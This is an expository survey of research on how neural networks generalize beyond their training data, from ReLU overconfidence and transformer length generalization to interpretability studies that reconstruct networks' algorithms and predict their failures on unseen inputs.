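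The method depends on the designer's knowledge. For bodies moving under gravity, the networks extrapolated better when the researchers gave each link the value m(x_v − x_u)/|x_v − x_u|³, where m is the mass of the neighbouring body v, and x_v and x_u are the bodies' positions. This is the law of gravity without its constant, so the researchers had already put most of the answer into the input.

### High confidence far from the data

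A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities, usually with softmax. Softmax gives class k, with score f_k, a probability of e^(f_k) divided by the sum of e^(f_r) over all classes r. Far from the training data, the scores of a ReLU network grow linearly, and so do the gaps between them. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 88%, a gap of 4 gives 98%, and a gap of 8 gives 99.97%.

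Hein and colleagues prove that as an input moves outward in almost every direction, the network's confidence in one class tends to 100%. The proof assumes that no two classes have scores with identical slopes in the outer pieces, and ordinary training almost never produces identical slopes. Dividing all scores by a constant is a common way to reduce overconfidence, but the network still reaches the same confidence farther out.

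They also multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor to measure how far from the training data a network reaches 99.9% confidence. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the median factor was 1.5. Extra training that penalised confidence on noise raised this to 3 × 10¹⁵, but for CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, the factor was still only 9.9.

The theorem does not strictly apply to valid images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But when the researchers forced the enlarged noise back into that range, the ordinarily trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of the samples.

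Some networks' predictions instead drift towards a constant. Rocha and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues on eight data sets with shifted inputs, in which this constant was roughly the best single answer for the training data as a whole. Many modern networks rescale their internal values at each layer, which prevents the growth that the theorem relies on. A constant answer can be just as wrong, and people may be less likely to suspect it because it looks ordinary.

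### Inputs longer than those in training

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or other symbols. Its attention layers let each position use information from other positions, though in language models only from earlier ones. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so it can process inputs longer than any in its training data. Researchers call success on these longer inputs length generalization.

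Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a way to predict whether a transformer will generalize to inputs longer than those it was trained on. They wrote tasks as programs in RASP-L, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. RASP-L has no loops, and a program can compare positions or move to the next one but cannot do other arithmetic on them. They conjectured that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that works only on the training lengths.

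When transformers were tested on copying sequences longer than those in training, their success depended on whether symbols repeated. If every symbol is different, the transformer can find the symbol it has just written in the original and output whatever came next. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 different symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. With only two symbols, each has many earlier occurrences, so the transformer must keep track of exact positions, and the transformers failed on longer sequences. They also did no better than chance at adding decimal numbers and at parity, which asks whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones, when inputs were only five tokens longer than those in training.

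Zhou and colleagues then used the conjecture to change the results. In ordinary addition, the first digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last digits. They had the transformer write the answer from right to left and added labels to match up the digits, so that a short program could do the addition. Once the training numbers had more than 40 digits, most runs were perfect on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. Writing out intermediate steps improved results on parity but worsened them on finding the most frequent symbol, where the steps required a longer program, as the conjecture implies. These interventions are better evidence for the conjecture than the original list of tasks, because a rule fitted to known successes and failures could easily have failed to predict their results.

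The conjecture had no proof, and RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so failing to find a program did not show that none existed. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) addressed both problems in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They imagine a learner that is given the correct answer for every input up to length n/2. From the transformers that fit those answers and accept inputs up to length n, it chooses one that is nearly the simplest. If a single idealised transformer with restricted use of positions solves the task at all lengths, then for every n above some length N₀, the chosen transformer is correct on all inputs up to length n.

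The proof works by elimination. Only a finite number of algorithms are simple enough for the learner to choose, and each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length. Once the training inputs are long enough to reveal a mistake in every wrong algorithm, only correct ones remain.

Huang and colleagues also prove that some tasks fall outside the guarantee. When a transformer of the restricted kind processes an input of length 2N, its computation on the second half requires just a summary of the first half, and the size of that summary grows only with log N. Copying an arbitrary string requires all N symbols of the first half, so no such transformer can do it for every N. The same holds for adding numbers of any length.

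Researchers tested a theory of when transformers can handle sequences longer than those they were trained on. They used 17 simple patterns, training on sequences of up to 50 symbols and testing on sequences of 101 to 150. For 13 patterns, they found a program in C-RASP, a formally defined language based on counting and related to RASP-L, and transformers succeeded on all 13. They proved that no C-RASP program of the relevant kind exists for the other four, and transformers failed on those. One of the four looks trivial. It consists of sequences of a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e is b.

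The guarantee does not give a value for N₀. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate a length C such that any two transformers of given sizes that agree on every input up to C agree on all inputs. They assume limited numerical precision and no position labels, because for more precise transformers such bounds are in the worst case impossible to compute. With N random training sequences of lengths up to K, their bound on the error for longer inputs is proportional to

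1 / (N × a(K)),

where a(K) is the chance of at least C successes in K trials that each succeed with probability 1/s, and s is the number of different symbols.

Suppose there are two symbols and C is 10. If K is below 10, a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee. At K = 10, a(K) is 1/1,024, and at K = 20 it is 0.59, so doubling the length reduces the number of sequences needed about 600-fold. Increasing K to 30 reduces the remaining number by less than half. The calculated C is usually far larger than 10, so the formula is more useful for choosing between longer and more numerous examples than for certifying a real model. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) similarly notes that in many cases neither a larger model nor more examples is the critical factor.

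Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what transformers can do, including C-RASP, and found that none explained all the results. Predictions that a task is hard were much more accurate than predictions that it is easy, because training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. Correct predictions sometimes had the wrong explanation. For example, several theories predict failure on parity because their idealised transformers cannot compute it, but the real transformers could not fit even the training data, which points to a problem with training.

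C-RASP also wrongly predicts that transformers will fail at k-hop induction, a task that involves finding an earlier occurrence of a symbol, moving to the symbol after it, and repeating this k times. Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers that could do the task even on inputs longer than those in training. C-RASP represents attention as plain counting, so it omits the ability to look up a position by its content. Like the study of the P-38's wing, it gives limits only for the part of the mechanism it includes.

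Changing a network's architecture can extend the range over which it works, as with the shortest-path networks. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat a block of layers more often for harder problems. This repetition supplies the loop that RASP-L lacks. These transformers generalized better to longer inputs on copying, parity and addition.

### Shortcuts that fit the training data

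A network that can represent the right rule may still learn another one that fits the same data. CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and collects a coin. In the standard levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin to random places, the trained agent still avoided obstacles competently but typically ran past the coin to the end of the level.

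Several rules can fit a model's training data but disagree on other inputs. The rule the model follows on those inputs is its generalization rule, and it can be hard to identify from a success rate. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels that got the coin in 59% of levels with random coin positions. A simple program that only moved and jumped to the right got the coin in 55.5% of levels, because the coin was often on its path. The agent's success rate is therefore weak evidence that it had even partly learned to seek coins, since the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding enemies.

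Training on more levels of the same kind would not have separated the two rules, but a modest change to the levels did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. The training data only had to cover enough positions to make "go right" fail. Someone who suspects a particular shortcut can design training data against it, but this does not remove shortcuts that nobody has thought of.

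### Must a model match the mechanism exactly?

Rocha and colleagues argue for a general criterion: a model generalizes outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts of the representation, and the operations that combine them, must correspond to those of the mechanism for every permitted input. A formula that squares x meets this criterion for y = x², but a chain of straight segments does not, however closely it fits.

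Neural networks that fail to extrapolate some functions succeed on others when they can represent the underlying mechanism. A ReLU network trained on |x| around zero extrapolates with almost no error, because the network is piecewise linear and the true function consists of two straight lines. If lack of data or poor training were the main reason networks fail outside their training range, they should fail on this function too. The training data must also include every bend in the function. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but one trained on three of them will not reproduce the other 47.

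The criterion applies to each output separately. Rocha and colleagues tested a model that computed the distance r from a centre exactly, ignored the angle, and used a fitted network to predict 1/r². Its error stayed at about 0.05 at unseen angles but rose to 4.88 at unseen distances, where a general-purpose network's error was 2.42. An engineer could have predicted this difference from the design alone by tracing which inputs pass through the fitted network.

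However, the criterion is too strict as a claim about all generalization. The constant period fitted to narrow pendulum swings has the wrong structure, yet its error stays within about 1% at more than twice the angles in its data. The criterion is close to true by definition if "generalizes" means exact agreement at any distance from the training data, but if it means an error within a stated tolerance, approximations can generalize over a limited range, and the practical question is how far that range extends.

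Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that the criterion is not a theorem. They would consider it refuted if a fitted model continued to agree exactly with a mechanism outside its representable class on shifts chosen by an adversary. Most engineering models would fail that test, including many that people use safely.

### Extrapolating from noise

Engression, a statistical method by Shen and Meinshausen, extrapolates from a weaker assumption. Most regression models assume Y = f(X) + ε, which adds random noise ε to the outcome. Engression assumes Y = f(X + η), which adds the noise η to the input instead. For example, patients who take the same dose of a drug may absorb different amounts.

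Suppose doses range from 0 to 3, the noise added to the dose lies between −1 and 1, and f always increases. At a dose of 3, outcomes range from f(2) to f(4), with the highest coming from the patients who absorbed the most. These outcomes provide information about f up to 4, although nobody received a dose above 3. If the noise were added to the outcome instead, the spread at a dose of 3 would provide no information about larger doses.

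Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, explain how comparing the whole distribution of outcomes at different inputs can separate the function f from the noise, provided the outcome rises or falls steadily with the noise. A neural network can approximate f without anyone knowing its formula. Assumptions about where the noise enters and about the direction of the curve can therefore be enough to extrapolate beyond the observed inputs.

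One could defend the exactness criterion by noting that the absorbed doses did reach 4, so the model is interpolating in the variable that matters. That is fair, but it means the limits of the data depend on the assumed mechanism. The scatter in the data provides a partial check on that mechanism, because noise of this kind produces more scatter where the curve is steeper.

The assumptions help only with the kind of extrapolation they cover. Šola and colleagues aim to predict the effects of drug combinations from data in which each patient receives one drug. Engression does this poorly, so they add assumptions about how the drugs interact. They also note that, for both their method and engression, the neural networks used in practice do not enforce all the conditions in the proofs.

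Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to text in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. In both training and use, they insert synonyms at random places in the text, and the model predicts the next word from the altered version. They report better predictions on text outside the training data and competitive predictions on familiar text.

### When training already covers the new case

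Pretraining, the initial training on very broad data, can remove the need to extrapolate. A cartoon cat is new to a classifier trained only on photographs, but not to one whose pretraining included cartoons. Xu and colleagues also suggest that pretraining may give inputs with similar meanings similar internal representations, which would put an unfamiliar input inside the range that later training covered. The theorems about straight lines still hold for the layers that follow, but the input would no longer take those layers outside their training range.

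Developers can arrange something similar while a model is working. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes transformers that solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out their reasoning in segments and summarising as they go. The total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude between training and testing, but the segments stayed about the same length. The paper treats this as a much easier problem than true length generalization, which is still hard to achieve reliably when the length increases by large factors.

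A model can also avoid the limits of its fitted parts by writing a program for another machine to run. Under Rocha and colleagues' criterion, a network that only proposes the program does not limit how far the program extrapolates. A correct addition program works on numbers far longer than any in the network's training data, although the network may still propose the wrong program.

Broad training makes it harder to say in advance where a model will fail. Altabaa and colleagues found that pretrained language models behave differently from small transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks, and they conclude that a theory of such models must account for the data and training as well as the architecture. The designer of a small experiment knows, for example, that no training sequence was longer than 50 symbols, but even a language model's developers may not know whether it answered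 a 50-digit sum correctly by using a general method of addition or because it was trained on sums of that length.

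## Finding a network's failures by reconstructing its algorithm

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to trace the steps by which a network turns an input into an output. If they can write those steps down as an algorithm, they can look for inputs on which it gives a wrong answer. Engineers could have found the fault in Ariane 5's navigation software the same way.

Researchers often start with attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information from one position to another. The positions a head reads from suggest what it may be doing. To test such a guess, they interfere with the network while it runs. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average value, which removes the information it carries. Patching replaces the output with one recorded on a different input or in a different network. If the proposed algorithm is right, the network's answer should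 change as the algorithm predicts.

### Adding one to a binary number

Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023), in *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, trained small transformers to add one to a binary number. The correct rule is recursive, meaning that it applies itself to a smaller part of the same problem. If the last digit is 0, the rule changes it to 1 and stops. If the last digit is 1, the rule changes it to 0 and adds one to the digits before it. The rule applies itself twice to turn 1011 (eleven) into 1100 (twelve), so the recursion depth is two.

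One of the networks wrote its answers from left to right, so it could not start from the last digit as the rule does. Its attention maps showed that one head attended to the digit just before the final run of zeros and stayed on it until the end of the answer. When the researchers changed digits the network had already written, it could still complete the rest correctly. When they moved the position label of the digit before the run to a random place, the network started the run there, writing a 1 and then zeros. It was evidently relying more on positions than on digits.

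From these tests they reconstructed a shortcut. The network finds the last 0 in the input, copies everything before it, writes a 1 and fills the remaining places with zeros. This is correct for every number that contains a 0. A number such as 111 has none, so the new 1 belongs before the start of the number. Numbers made up only of 1s also have the greatest recursion depth for their length.

The network failed on such numbers every time. In 91% of all its failures, the answer was one zero too short, as the flaw would produce. For example, 111 (seven) would become 100 (four) instead of 1000 (eight). Only 17 of the numbers from 1 to 131,072, the largest training range, consist entirely of ones, so a random test set of 10,000 would contain about one of them. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), a longer version of the study, concludes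 that such shortcuts miss edge cases that are under-represented in training.

The 2023 paper presents the failures at the greatest depths first and then derives them from the algorithm. It therefore supports the claim that the reconstruction is right more strongly than the claim that the researchers would have found the failures without testing.

The reconstruction also applies only to the network it came from. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the order of the digits, a network learned a different algorithm, which writes zeros until it has written a 1 and then copies the rest. At a low learning rate, which makes each training step smaller, the head that marked the start of the run did not appear. When training covered only recursion depths up to three, a network trained at the low rate lost more accuracy on the test, although its training accuracy was still nearly perfect.

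### Addition and the long carry

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, studied a transformer with one layer and three attention heads that adds two five-digit numbers. It writes the answer from left to right, so it has to work out each carry before it reaches the digits that cause it. For a typical digit of the answer, the three heads supply:

- the sum of the two digits in that column, without any carry;
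- whether the next column to the right adds up to 10 or more, to exactly 9, or to neither;
- whether the column after that adds up to 10 or more.

The researchers think the rest of the layer stores the correct digit for each of the 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. They did not test this, but they did test the heads by ablation. On questions without carries, removing the head that adds the column's own digits raised the average loss, a measure of error, from 0.05 to 3.7. Removing either of the other heads raised it only to 0.08.

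The algorithm gives the right answer for 45 + 55. The tens add up to 9 and the ones to 10, so the carry passes through the tens and the hundreds digit is 1. In 445 + 555, the carry starts in the ones and has to pass through both the tens and the hundreds. The heads that supply the thousands digit do not reach the ones, so the algorithm gives 0 instead of 1 for the thousands digit. Quirke and Barez report that they predicted this failure from their analysis and then confirmed it by experiment. The loss was low on sums like 45 + 55 and high on sums like 445 + 555. A second network, with a different random start, training method and answer format, had the same weakness.

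The algorithm also implies roughly how often the network should fail. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 45 add up to 10 or more. The chance that a carry starts in a given column and passes through the next two is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. Such a carry can start in three columns of a five-digit sum, so it occurs in 1.35% of random sums. A network that failed on exactly these sums would be right 98.65% of the time. For 15-digit sums, the share with such a carry rises to nearly 6%.

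Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) report in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* that the original network was 99% accurate, and describe how they removed its weakness. Adding more long carries to the training data made the one-layer network learn faster but did not reduce its final error. Neither extra heads nor extra steps before the first digit of the answer helped. The smallest network that worked had two layers with three heads each. This fits the reconstruction, since more examples of long carries are of little use to a network that cannot pass the carry along.

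The researchers trained 46 networks, most of them with two or three layers, on data that included many rare cases, and 29 of them made fewer than 10 errors in a million questions. In the accurate networks that add, the researchers found the components of an exact algorithm. The algorithm labels each column 1 if the column certainly produces a carry, 0 if it certainly does not, and U if its digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the columns to its right. To combine two neighbouring labels, the algorithm takes the left one unless it is U, and the right one if it is. The columns of 445 + 555 have the labels U, U and 1, which combine to 1, the correct thousands digit.

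Researchers tested whether their map of one five-digit network was complete by keeping the 48 of its 152 components that were on the map and replacing the output of the others with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, but it kept none when they used a random set of 48 components instead. The same test revealed a gap in the map of a six-digit network that adds and subtracts. With only the mapped components, that network kept about half its accuracy on subtractions with a positive answer. The missing components were attention heads that duplicated one another's work, so removing any one of them had made almost no difference. Restoring about ten of them raised the figure to at least 94%. Removing components one at a time can therefore miss part of a mechanism and any failures it causes.

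### Tracing every error to one carry

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, used another method to find what information a network's internal activity carries. They trained a second network to generate inputs that produce nearly the same activity at a chosen point. The activity there encodes what those inputs have in common. For example, if the inputs are addition problems whose two numbers always have 6 and 8 as their hundreds digits while the other digits vary, the activity encodes only the hundreds digits.

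A two-layer network added three-digit numbers with 98.01% accuracy. To produce the first digit of the answer, it combined the hundreds digits with the carry from the tens, but it did not consistently include a carry that began in the ones. In 247 + 156 = 403, for example, the carry from the ones brings the tens to 10, which raises the first digit from 3 to 4. All of the network's mistakes came from this gap.

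The error rate fits this explanation closely. The missing carry matters only when the tens digits add up to 9 (10% of sums), the ones digits add up to 10 or more (45%), and the hundreds digits add up to 9 or less (36 of 81 cases). If the hundreds digits add up to more than 9, the first digit is 1 anyway. Multiplying these shares gives 2.0% of sums, and the network was wrong on 1.99%. The researchers were explaining mistakes they had already seen, but someone who knew only the algorithm could have calculated how common those mistakes would be.

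### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

These networks were built for a single kind of task, but Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a general language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They examined its ability to predict where each line should end in a text with limited line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. A person can see that the word will not fit, but the model receives only a series of numbers that stand for tokens, with no information about how many characters each one has.

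The researchers found that it solves the task in four steps:

- Attention heads in the first layers estimate how many characters have appeared since the last line break. They start from the number of tokens, at about four characters each, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
- A similar process measures the width of earlier lines.
- Other heads compare the two numbers to estimate how much room is left.
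- Later layers combine this with the length of the likely next word.

The model represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions, rather than as a single growing number. In the comparison step, a head in effect rotates the curve for the current count against the curve for the line width, so that the two match best when the line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and together they give a finer estimate than any one could alone.

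To test the account, the researchers replaced the model's activity for a count of 42 characters with its average activity for other counts, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. Removing the six-dimensional part of the activity had a large effect only where the correct next token was a line break.

The researchers then used the mechanism to look for inputs that would disrupt it. The counting depends on heads that attend to the previous line break to find where the line starts. The researchers noticed that in other kinds of text, some of these heads attend to the characters @@ instead. Programmers' lists of code changes use @@ as a separator, so counting from it can make sense there, but not in ordinary prose. They therefore inserted @@ into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line. As they had predicted, the heads attended to @@ as well as to the line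 break, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a new line.

They call this a "visual illusion", by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. To test whether any odd insertion would have this effect, they tried 180 pairs of characters. A line break usually remained the most likely continuation, but a few pairs, most of them related to code, strongly disrupted the prediction. Pairs that received more of the heads' attention tended to have a larger effect. The researchers had identified @@ in advance from the mechanism, but they found the other disruptive pairs by trying them.

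The account still does not give the full range of conditions under which the model breaks lines correctly. The researchers did not study how the model combines earlier lines of different widths, handles words made of several tokens, or allows for uncertainty in its count. A failure could begin in any of these parts.

### When part of the mechanism is known

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available language model with 8 billion parameters, on questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Earlier research had found that the model answers them by ordinary addition. June is month 6, and 6 + 4 = 10, which is October. The model represents each number as positions on several circles. For example, 3, 13 and 23 share one position on a circle with a period of 10, so that position gives the number's last digit.

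The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but it was right on only 36.3% of all questions with sums up to 96. The researchers gave it extra training on sums up to 24 in two ways. One method trained it on the correct answers, and the other only pushed its internal activity towards more exact circles, without using the answers.

| Sum | Correct before extra training | After training on answers | After training on circles |
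|---|---|---|---|
| 2–24 | 79.0% | 100.0% | 96.8% |
| 25–48 | 22.9% | 78.0% | 66.9% |
| 49–96 | 27.4% | 58.6% | 67.9% |
| All | 36.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

These are the best results from many training set-ups. When the researchers chose the set-up by its accuracy on sums of 25 to 36, both methods averaged 62.8%. When they trained the model on answers over wider ranges, it got almost everything right inside each range, but the improvement often extended only about 12 beyond it. No one could have predicted this just from knowing that the model uses addition, because addition works the same way for large sums as for small ones.

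Both kinds of training made the circles more exact. To test whether inexact circles had caused the original errors, Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model and left everything else unchanged. Its accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. When they instead copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activity differed most, accuracy rose to between 65% and 69%. Those directions mainly encoded the sum, in a part of the activity outside the circles the researchers had trained.

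The circles are still relevant, since training the model towards circles in a random part of its activity lowered its accuracy to 28.4%. But a researcher who knew only about the circles would have explained the errors incorrectly and expected an ineffective repair to work.

The same study shows that a description of a mechanism also has a range of validity. In Llama, the character count follows a helix, a curve shaped like a spring. For counts from 20 to 150, an ideal helix accounted for 69% of the variation in the relevant activity of the original model, and 93% after the researchers trained the model towards that shape. When they extended the range to 300 characters, the figures fell to 18% and 34%. An ideal helix would begin a second turn at about 155 characters, but the model's activity showed no second turn in the three dimensions they measured.

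A model can still work where the helix fits it poorly. Over line widths up to 300, the model trained on the helix missed the correct place for a line break by 7.3 characters on average, compared with 13.5 for the original model. It must have represented long lines in a way the helix does not describe. Anyone who uses a reconstruction to predict a failure therefore has to check whether the network itself fails outside the range that the reconstruction describes.

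### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

A network may not have a single algorithm to reconstruct. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary motion, and it learned to predict the planets' future paths accurately. When they trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's, and that law differed from one part of the data to another. The researchers conclude that the network had learned piecemeal rules.

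This test is indirect, because a network can predict an orbit without calculating any force. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes the result with this contrast and investigates why the force law did not emerge, which the earlier study left unclear.

Two rules that both fit the training data can give different results outside it. A fixed ellipse and Newton's law both give the right path for one planet orbiting one star, but only Newton's law still does when a second large planet disturbs the orbit. If a network uses different rules for different parts of its data, researchers would have to find the limit of each rule and what determines which one applies.

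### The problem of scale

Most full reconstructions concern small networks. The network that adds 1 to binary numbers has four layers, and the accurate addition networks have about 10 million adjustable numbers, roughly a thousandth as many as Llama-3.1-8B. *InversionView* studied a larger model, its largest, with 1.5 billion, but examined only selected attention heads in it.

A small network's algorithm may also be a poor guide to how a large one does the same task. According to Quirke and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers using a mix of lookup tables and rough estimates of size, whereas their own networks use an exact algorithm. They do not claim that their findings apply to the most capable models.

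These studies are also limited by their choice of tasks. A computer can check the answers to every task, so researchers could generate as many test cases as they needed. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying things a model does consistently well, because the mechanisms are then likely to be clearer. That is sensible for learning how networks compute, but it favours tasks on which the model seldom fails. Even for line breaking, they say their geometric analysis took researchers a lot of time and is difficult to extend to concepts that are harder to measure than a count. For most abilities of a large model, researchers have to predict its behaviour on new inputs from partial evidence of how it works.

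## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from partial internal evidence

Researchers who cannot reconstruct a network's whole algorithm may still find a sign inside it that predicts which rule it will follow on unfamiliar inputs, or which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Researchers disagree about whether such a sign must help cause the behaviour or need only correlate with it.

### Counting or nesting brackets

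Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening bracket. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on such strings.

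The counting rule and the nesting rule give different answers for the string `())(()`. Adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket gives a running total of 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0. The total ends at zero, so the counting rule gives "true". But it falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no opening bracket to match, so the nesting rule gives "false". The researchers tested every model on 1,000 strings of this kind.

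Some models followed the counting rule and others came close to the nesting rule. A third group of 18 models based their answer only on the first bracket, giving "true" if it was an opening one. These models cannot have used that rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. The researchers suggest that the rule was left over from early training, and that the models had learned to suppress it only on such strings.

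To predict a model's rule, Li and colleagues looked at where its attention heads attend from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Some heads gave every position with a negative running total more attention than all the other positions, or gave every such position less. In the example, such a head would attend to the third bracket either more or less than to every other bracket. This suggests that the model tracks nesting. The researchers flagged a model if at least one head did this on 80% or more of the relevant training-like strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of the flagged models mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. The flag missed about a third of the models that mostly followed the rule.

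The number of layers and other training settings also affect which rule a model learns, so attention might add no information beyond those settings. The researchers compared the two using AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen nesting model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen model of another kind. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Evidence used for the forecast | AUROC, random test models | AUROC, unseen training settings |
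|---|---|---|
| A head that tracks nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The settings gave the best forecasts when the researchers already knew how other models with the same settings behaved. For settings they had not seen, only the attention patterns were still informative. The general statistics, such as the largest amount of attention on any one position, did as well as the head that tracks nesting, even though they do not measure nesting. A good forecast therefore did not require an interpretation, but the statistics had to be fitted to models whose behaviour was already known.

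### Signs that do not cause what they predict

To test whether the heads cause the behaviour they predict, the researchers in the same study replaced every head's attention pattern with equal attention to all earlier positions. Most heads that track nesting are one of two types. A violation-detecting head attends to positions where the running total is negative. A sign-matching head attends to those positions if the total is also negative at the end of the string, and to the remaining positions otherwise. In `())(()`, a violation-detecting head would attend to the third bracket and a sign-matching head to the other five.

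After the ablation, models with violation-detecting heads followed the nesting rule less often on the new strings, as expected if those heads help apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so those heads had been suppressing the rule even though their attention patterns predicted that the models would follow it. Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads are by-products of learning the rule, or that they malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

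This finding is weaker evidence about forecasting than it first appears, because the suppressing heads were identified by their sign-matching pattern on the new strings. A forecaster would have only training-like strings. When the researchers classified heads by their behaviour on those strings, ablating either type tended to make models follow the nesting rule less. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on training-like strings switched to detecting violations on the new ones.

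Ablating attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had substantial effects on the new strings. Across the models, the two effects had a correlation of just 0.24, which is unsurprising given how little accuracy on familiar strings changed. A researcher who ablated attention only on familiar strings would have concluded that it hardly mattered.

A further experiment, with 79 models that turn statements into questions, gives clearer evidence that an early sign of how a model will behave need not be the cause of that behaviour. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" A model that moves the main clause's auxiliary produces the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" In the training sentences, the first auxiliary always belonged to the main clause, so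 both rules worked.

In 59 of the models, a head in the first three layers attended strongly to the main auxiliary on training-like sentences. About 76% of these models mostly followed the grammatical rule on new sentences. The published figures imply that about 8 of the other 20 models, and 67% of all the models, did the same, so knowing whether a model has such a head improves the forecast only moderately, possibly because a head that attends to the first auxiliary would show the same pattern on the training sentences.

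Ablating these heads changed the average result on new sentences by less than one percentage point. This does not prove that the heads are irrelevant, because other heads may perform the same function, as in the subtraction network, where duplicate heads made each other's role hard to detect. The forecast did not depend on showing that the heads were a cause of the result.

### Predicting which answers are wrong

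Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue for signs that do have a causal role. Instead of comparing many models, they predict which answers of a single model are wrong. They mainly studied the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks:

- finding which of two names appears only once in a short text;
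- deciding whether a price lies between two others;
- naming the country a city is in;
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge;
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books.

They then changed the prompts in ways that should not affect how to solve the task, for example by adding spelling mistakes or using a different currency.

Both methods start from an intermediate result that the researchers think the model computes. In the names task, this is whether the correct name comes first or second. To locate it, they use patching, copying part of the model's activity between prompts that it answers correctly. They adjust which part they copy until the answer changes as the proposed algorithm predicts.

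Their first method, counterfactual simulation, uses this part of the activity to check a new answer:

1. The model reads "Anna and Ben were working at the school. Ben decided to give a book to" and answers "Anna", the first name.
2. The researchers copy the activity that should encode "first".
3. They insert it while the model processes a similar prompt in which Carol and David are working and Carol gives away the book. The model normally answers this one correctly with "David", the second name.
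4. If the copied activity does encode "first", the model should now answer "Carol".
5. The researchers repeat this with other prompts. The more consistently the model gives the expected answer, the higher the score.

A low score suggests that the model did not reach "Anna" by its usual method, so the answer is less likely to be right.

Value probing, the other method, reads the same activity with a probe (a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity) and doesn't insert the activity anywhere. The probe learns to tell "first" from "second" using prompts that the model answers correctly. The score for a new prompt is the higher of the two probabilities the probe assigns. Value probing takes less computation than counterfactual simulation, which needs an extra run of the model for every prompt into which the researchers insert the activity.

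Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions under 8 of the 10 changed conditions and improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. When Huang and colleagues replaced the American names with Chinese ones, counterfactual simulation separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence in its answer. An ordinary probe, trained on correct and wrong answers at the last word of the prompt, scored 0.607, down from 0.822 on the original prompts. Value probing was less reliable and scored only 0.611 with the Chinese names.

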